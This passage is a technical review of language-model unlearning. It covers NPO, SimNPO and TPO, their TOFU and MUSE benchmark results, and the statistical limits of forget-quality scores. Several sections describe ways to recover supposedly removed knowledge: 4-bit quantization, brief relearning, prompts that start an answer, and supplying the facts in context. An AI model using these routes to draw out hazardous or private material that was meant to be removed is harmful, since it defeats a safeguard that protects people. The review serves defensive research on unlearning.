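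Zhang and colleagues also ran a small experiment to test how unlearning affects retained data. They trained a simple classifier on 200 examples to forget and 1,000 to keep, then compared each unlearned model's predictions with those of the retrained model. On the forget set, nearly every method came close to the retrained model within 1,200 steps. On the retain set, GA kept moving away from the retrained model, even with a retain loss, which adds ordinary training on the retain set during unlearning. NPO with a retain loss moved away slowly and then levelled off.

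### The TOFU experiments

For language models, the team used TOFU, a benchmark from Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024). It contains 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers written by GPT-4. Since the authors don't exist, a model can learn about them only through fine-tuning on the 4,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on all the pairs and then tried to make it forget 1, 5 or 10 percent of the authors. With this design, the retrained model takes little compute to produce, because it needs only another round of fine-tuning without the forget set. The design also makes the task different from the one that motivated the paper, in which private or copyrighted text enters a model during its main training.

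TOFU scores forgetting by comparing the unlearned model with the retrained one. For each question about a forgotten author, it computes a truth ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{average probability of five wrong answers}}{\text{probability of a paraphrase of the right answer}}$$

with each probability adjusted for the answer's length. A low ratio means that the model favours the right answer. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the ratios from the two models by finding the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. Forget quality is the p-value of this test, roughly the chance of seeing so large a gap if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Zhang and colleagues counted anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

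Maini and colleagues calculate model utility from three measures: the probability of the right answer, the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer, and a version of the truth ratio. They apply each measure to questions about the retained authors, real authors and general facts, then take the harmonic mean of the nine scores. The harmonic mean falls sharply if any one score is close to zero. With eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.80 and the harmonic mean is 0.08.

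When the task was to forget two authors (1 percent), some older methods passed the 0.05 threshold for forget quality, and NPO came close to a perfect score. GA peaked after six steps and then declined steeply. With ten authors (5 percent), only versions of NPO passed. With 20 (10 percent), NPO with a retain loss was the only method that passed while keeping most of the model's utility. Zhang and colleagues plotted every method at the epoch where its forget quality peaked. This favours unstable methods such as GA, whose peak a real user would probably miss, but GA still failed at 5 and 10 percent. NPO's forget quality rose and then levelled off.

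Fan and colleagues later reported results for the 5 percent task. NPO with a retain loss had a forget quality of 0.79, against about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ for GA. Its utility was 0.57, compared with 0.62 before unlearning and zero for GA. NPO therefore prevented the collapse of the whole model, but it also caused forgetting about authors that the model was supposed to remember. For those authors, the overlap with the reference answers fell from 0.98 to 0.47. Utility fell only slightly because scores on general facts barely changed and a few other scores rose.

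The retain loss contributed more than Zhang and colleagues expected. On the 10 percent task, they varied its weight from 0 to 5. Utility rose throughout, and forget quality also improved up to a weight of about 2 before declining. They conjecture that the retain loss preserves the form of the answers while NPO removes the particular facts, and the sample outputs fit this. Asked about a forgotten author, the model gave a fluent answer of the usual form with the wrong details, much as the retrained model would. Methods that trained the model to reply "I don't know" often made it give the same reply to commonsense questions.

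The team then tested NPO on forget sets much larger than those in the benchmark's original tasks. When the model had to forget 20 or 30 percent of the authors, NPO with a retain loss was the only method with forget quality above the 0.05 threshold. At 50 percent, its forget quality fell to about 0.001 with the standard weights, but raising the retain loss weight to 5 brought it back above the threshold. At 90 percent, or 180 of the 200 authors, a weight of 12 had the same effect. Utility stayed above 0.55 in both cases.

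In 2024, these were the first meaningful results at such sizes, but the evaluation was less demanding than it sounds. The forget quality score still used only questions about the 20 authors in the 10 percent task, so it didn't test most of what the model was supposed to forget. Choosing the right weight also required comparing against the retrained model, and anyone who has that model doesn't need unlearning.

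### What a high p-value can hide

A p-value above 0.05 means that the test found no clear difference between two models, which is much weaker than showing that they are the same. How large a difference the test can miss depends on the number of questions. With $n$ questions for each model, the gap between the two distributions has to exceed about

$$1.36\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

before the p-value drops below 0.05. Two forgotten authors provide 40 questions, so the distributions can be 30 percentage points apart and still pass. With 300 questions, the most that Zhang and colleagues used, the limit is 11 points. Maini and colleagues' own checks illustrate the effect. A model that had forgotten nothing scored about $5 \times 10^{-4}$ on the 1 percent task and $10^{-19}$ on the 10 percent task. Forget quality therefore can't be compared across tasks of different sizes, and a pass on the smallest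 one says little.

A broken model can also pass the forget quality test. If it produces gibberish, it may give right and wrong answers similarly low probabilities, and its truth ratios can then resemble those of a model that was never trained on data about the authors. Maini and colleagues point this out themselves, and it is why forget quality is read together with utility.

Even a perfect score on both would not show that the knowledge is gone. The test covers a fixed set of questions and compares probabilities for a few prepared answers to each. A model could match the retrained one on all of them and still hold the facts in its weights, and a differently worded question or a little further training might bring them out. NPO's mechanism gives some reason to suspect this. The weight it gives each update depends only on the probability of the answer to be forgotten, so the updates shrink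 once that answer becomes unlikely, whether the model has lost the fact or merely stopped stating it. Zhang and colleagues left to future work the question of adversarial prompts, which are written to extract what a model would normally not reveal.

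## Later tests of NPO and of unlearning in general

Within months of its publication, NPO became a standard baseline for new unlearning methods, and other groups tested it on harder material than questions about invented authors. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, used it to make models forget the Harry Potter novels and a set of BBC news articles roughly five times as long as TOFU's forget data. They chose base models that had not seen these texts and then fine-tuned the models on them, so the models still learned the material late in training, as in TOFU.

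### Books and news articles

MUSE has six criteria. The model should not recite the forgotten text, answer questions about it, or show signs of having been trained on it. It should also keep its other knowledge, even when the forget set is large or when several unlearning requests arrive one after another.

The test for signs of training works because a model tends to give its training text unusually high probabilities. After unlearning, an unusually low probability can also reveal that a text was used in training. The membership score is zero when forgotten articles are as hard to distinguish from never-seen ones as they are with the retrained model. It is negative when the model has forgotten too little and positive when it has forgotten too much. The other columns show overlap with the correct text, from 0 to 100.

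| Model (news articles) | Reciting forgotten text | Answering questions on it | Membership | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0 | 55.0 |
| NPO alone | 0 | 0 | 24.4 | 0 |
| NPO with ordinary training on the retain set | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
| NPO kept close to the original model on the retain set | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |

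Without a retain loss, NPO collapsed, just as GA did. Lee and colleagues stopped each run at the first epoch where retained knowledge fell below the retrained model's, so the collapse took at most one epoch. NPO's slower movement gave little protection here.

With ordinary training on the retain set, NPO removed too much of the articles' wording and too little of their content. The model could hardly recite them, but it answered questions about them far better than the retrained model did. The membership score of 105.8 means that, given one forgotten article and one that the model had never seen, an outsider could pick the forgotten one about 97 times in 100. Unlearning of this kind does not help someone hide that their records were in the training data. The other retain loss, which keeps predictions on the retain set close to the original model's, reversed the failure and left the membership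 signal almost unchanged.

On the novels, NPO with ordinary retain training removed all the recitation and knowledge that the tests could detect, but the model's score on related fan-wiki pages fell from 66.9 to 22.8. Retained knowledge also declined as Lee and colleagues enlarged the news forget set to 3.3 million tokens or split it into four successive requests.

### SimNPO and a word-by-word variant

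Fan and colleagues attribute part of this to the reference model. NPO measures progress by how far an answer's probability has fallen from its starting value, which is a poor measure of how close it is to the probability the retrained model would give. Suppose the original model gives one answer a probability of 1 in 2 and another a probability of 1 in 500, while the retrained model would give each 1 in 1,000. When both probabilities have fallen to a hundredth of their starting values, NPO gives the answers the same weight, even though the first, at 1 in 200, is still too likely and the second, at 1 in 50,000, is already far below the target.

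Simply deleting the reference model from NPO's weight would leave a constant, which is gradient ascent again. Fan and colleagues instead borrowed from SimPO, a version of DPO that has no reference model and adjusts for length. Write $|y|$ for the number of tokens in an answer and $q = \pi_\theta(y|x)^{1/|y|}$ for their typical (geometric mean) probability. With its optional margin set to zero, the SimNPO loss is

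$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\text{mean}\,\log\big(1+q^{\beta}\big), \qquad \text{with gradient weight } \frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2q^{\beta}}{1+q^{\beta}}$$

The formula is the same as NPO's, except that $q$ replaces $r$ and the weight is divided by the answer's length. At $\beta = 1$, a ten-token answer whose tokens typically have probability 0.9 gets a weight of 0.095. The weight falls to 0.018 if the typical probability is 0.1, and to 0.024 if the probability stays at 0.9 but the answer has 40 tokens. Weights therefore differ between answers from the first step, whereas NPO's all start at 1. Like NPO, SimNPO has no natural stopping point.

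TOFU provides only weak evidence that NPO unlearns short answers less well than long ones. NPO's forget quality, which is a p-value, was 0.58 on the shorter half of the answers and 0.81 on the longer half. With 100 questions in each half, those values correspond to largest gaps of about 11 and 9 percentage points between the distributions, so the two halves barely differ. A small experiment on synthetic sequences is more convincing. To forget the short sequences as well as the retrained model did, NPO had to do more damage to retained data than SimNPO. The effect of memorization is also clearer, since NPO's forget quality dropped to nearly zero on the answers that the original model had memorized most strongly.

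SimNPO improved only modestly on NPO overall in TOFU's 5 percent task. Forget quality rose from 0.79 to 0.99, but utility rose by only 0.01 and overlap with the reference answers on retained authors by only 0.07. The gain was larger on the Harry Potter task, where SimNPO scored 48 for retained knowledge and NPO scored 24.

Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, looked at which words in each answer NPO suppresses unnecessarily. To forget where an author was born, a model only has to forget the name of the city, but NPO also makes "was", "born" and "in" less likely. Their method first separates unwanted words from general ones. For TOFU they used ChatGPT to do this, which would be awkward with private data because it means giving the text to another model. For MUSE they used DistilBERT, a small model that predicts hidden words, and treated every word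 it predicted correctly as general.

Confining NPO to the unwanted words was not enough, because utility still fell by 74%. Zhou and colleagues point to softmax. A word's probability falls if its own raw score, or logit, goes down, but also if the scores of other words go up, which disturbs the rest of the model's vocabulary. Their method, Targeted Preference Optimization (TPO), therefore acts on the logits directly:

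$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TPO}} = \text{mean}\Big[-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(\beta(\bar z_{\text{ref}}-\bar z_\theta)\big) \;-\; \log P_\theta(\text{general words})\Big]$$

Here $\bar z$ is the average logit of the unwanted words, computed for both the reference model and the current one. The second term is the ordinary training loss on the general words. On TOFU's 10% task, TPO kept 70% of the original utility and had the best forget quality of the methods tested.

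On MUSE's news articles, TPO with retain training had a membership score of −6, against 110 for NPO. However, the TPO model reproduced more of the text to be forgotten than the retrained model did (29 against 20) and answered questions about it better than the NPO model did (55 against 45). The same experiments cast doubt on SimNPO's news result. Fan and colleagues had reported a membership score of 73, meaning too much forgetting, but Zhou and colleagues got −97, meaning almost none. Since two groups got opposite failures from the same method on the same benchmark, small differences between methods in a single paper are weak evidence that one is better.

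### Wider comparisons

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) first tested metrics used to measure unlearning. They trained 30 models on TOFU's forget data in various forms and 30 without it, and checked how well each of 12 metrics separated the two groups. The truth ratio, on which forget quality is based, did best, scoring 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. They then trained unlearned models further on the forget set to see how quickly they relearned it. In this test, a metric scores 1 if models that pass it relearn no faster than the retrained model. The truth ratio scored 0.43.

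Next they compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU, giving each 27 tuning trials. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three scores. The RMU method disrupts the model's internal vectors on the text to be forgotten.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
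| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |

NPO's low total comes almost entirely from its privacy score, which is measured with membership tests like the one in MUSE. Without that score, the harmonic mean would be 0.68 for NPO and 0.48 for SimNPO. NPO forgot more than the retrained model did, and this excess reveals that the forgotten data was in the original training set. The tuning probably made this worse, because Dorna and colleagues chose settings by forgetting and utility alone, which rewards forgetting too much. They left privacy out because its tests need a retrained model. They warn that other ways of combining the scores produce very different rankings.

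The newest evaluation, *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026), measured how sensitive a model's error on a text is to each weight, and how much unlearning changes that pattern. It did this for the forget set, for neighbouring material that the model should retain, and for general text. When used to remove hazardous knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B, NPO changed the pattern by about 6% on the forget set and 12% on neighbouring material. SimNPO's figures were almost the same.

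NPO cut the model's accuracy more on the forgotten subject (29%) than on its neighbours (16%), although the internal result looks like collateral damage. Across the 12 methods, the internal and behavioural gaps were essentially uncorrelated, so it isn't clear what the internal measure predicts. The pattern also isn't a fixed property of NPO, because on the Harry Potter task the change was 13% on the forget set and only 0.03% on neighbouring text.

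NPO's results also depend heavily on what goes into the retain set. *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (2026) uses NPO to make an agent forget particular recorded ways of doing tasks. The agent's success rate on the target tasks fell from 91.5% to 1.2% when the retain data came from other tasks, but only to 87.9% when the retain data showed alternative ways of doing the target tasks. In *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025) applied NPO to models that handle images as well as text. These models forgot less well when the question came as text alone.

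### Removed or only suppressed?

Developers often store a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, a step called quantization. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), a different group from NPO's inventors, found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that this alone can undo unlearning. At full precision, models unlearned by methods with a retain loss kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, compared with 83% at 4 bits. NPO with a retain loss had cut the score for reciting the Harry Potter novels to 0.4, but at 4 bits the score was 66, not far from the original model's 85 at that precision.

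Rounding explains this result. If the largest weight in a block is 200, 4-bit storage rounds every weight to a multiple of 25, and 8-bit storage to a multiple of about 1.6. If unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 5, 4-bit storage rounds both values to 0, which erases the change, while 8-bit storage keeps them distinct. This fits the experiments, in which 8-bit storage restored very little. Rounding adds no information about Harry Potter, so the text must still have been in the unlearned model's weights.

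Unlearning changes the weights so little because its step sizes are small, often about a thirtieth of those used in pretraining, and because the retain loss limits how far the weights can move. Both protect the model's utility. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried larger steps but updated only the parts of the network that react most strongly to the forget set. With NPO, this kept recitation of the novels at zero even at 4-bit precision, but the retained-knowledge score at full precision fell from 57 to 46, and the results depended heavily on the settings.

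The other main test is relearning, in which a model trains again on forgotten examples. The results are harder to interpret because the model may be learning the examples afresh, but fast recovery suggests that it had retained the knowledge. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, found that brief training on a small part of the forget set almost restored an NPO model's original performance on a hazardous-knowledge test. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) saw substantial recovery for NPO, SimNPO and RMU. GA models recovered little, but only because they had already collapsed.

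Fan, Jia and colleagues tried to make NPO sturdier with sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. Applied to unlearning, it becomes a contest between the developer and someone who shifts the weights by a small amount $\delta$:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\delta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

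For small $\rho$, the worst shift follows the gradient of the forget loss, and the inner problem reduces to $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \rho\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\|$. Training then moves the weights away from regions where the loss is steep, so a small change to them no longer restores what the model had forgotten.

The smoothed version forgot as much as plain NPO, with a small loss of general accuracy. It kept most of its forgetting after the mildest relearning, but heavier relearning still recovered much of the knowledge. NPO's inventors had left open the question of adversarial prompts. The smoothed version held up against them, while plain NPO lost much of its effect. Plain NPO had barely changed the first few tokens of an answer, so a prompt that gets the answer started can bring out the rest. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* proposes a further repair: recalibrating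 models already unlearned with NPO, SimNPO or the smoothed version. In its tests the calibration relies on a retrained model, which limits its practical use.

### What a prompt can put back

Even if unlearning did remove the knowledge from the weights, a user could still supply it in the prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that a capable model can then combine it with its other knowledge, so controlling the use of forbidden knowledge also requires filtering the model's inputs and outputs.

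How serious this objection is depends on what the user must supply. A single missing fact fits in a sentence, and a model with a search tool may find it without help. A skill that takes many textbooks to teach is harder to restore this way, though long prompts have made it easier. The objection is strongest when unlearning is meant to prevent a harmful act.

This objection has much less force for privacy and copyright. A user who pastes a medical record into a prompt already has the record, so the model has revealed nothing. The patient wants the model to be unable to disclose the record to people who don't have it, or to show that it was in the training data. Ataee and Triantafillou use a distinction from earlier work between "untraining", which removes the influence of particular data, and "unlearning" in the narrower sense, which removes a whole concept or ability. In-context learning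 defeats only the attempt to remove an ability. This reply defends the goal but not NPO's record in reaching it, since NPO has done worst at removing traces of membership in the training data.

### Keeping the knowledge out

The most direct alternative to unlearning is never to train on the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. These models withstood more than ten times as much further training on the subject as models with safeguards added afterwards, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models could still use the information when it appeared in the prompt, as expected from Shumailov and colleagues' argument.

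Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it can't be used for deletion requests that arrive after training. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) instead unlearns the material by an ordinary method, then trains a fresh network to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. The new network mostly doesn't pick up knowledge that the unlearned model retains but no longer expresses. A variant reduces compute by starting the new network from a partly scrambled copy of the unlearned model instead of random weights. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the variant's strongest setting was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and needed 60 to 80 percent of the compute.

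In the same work, the researchers took a model that had the unwanted knowledge and trained it to imitate one that had never had it. This is about the best outcome that unlearning by training on outputs could achieve, but a little further training still brought the knowledge back. Matching the retrained model's answers is therefore not enough to show that the knowledge is gone, which bears on every benchmark above.

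For a large model, 60 percent of the original compute is an enormous amount, whereas NPO takes only a little fine-tuning. NPO could supply the first step of distillation, but the new network would also copy any damage NPO had done to retained knowledge. Filtering is the option that a developer has reported using in a released model. In the model card for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from August 2025, OpenAI reports that it filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the pretraining data, reusing filters built for GPT-4o. There seems to be no comparable public account of NPO in a released model.
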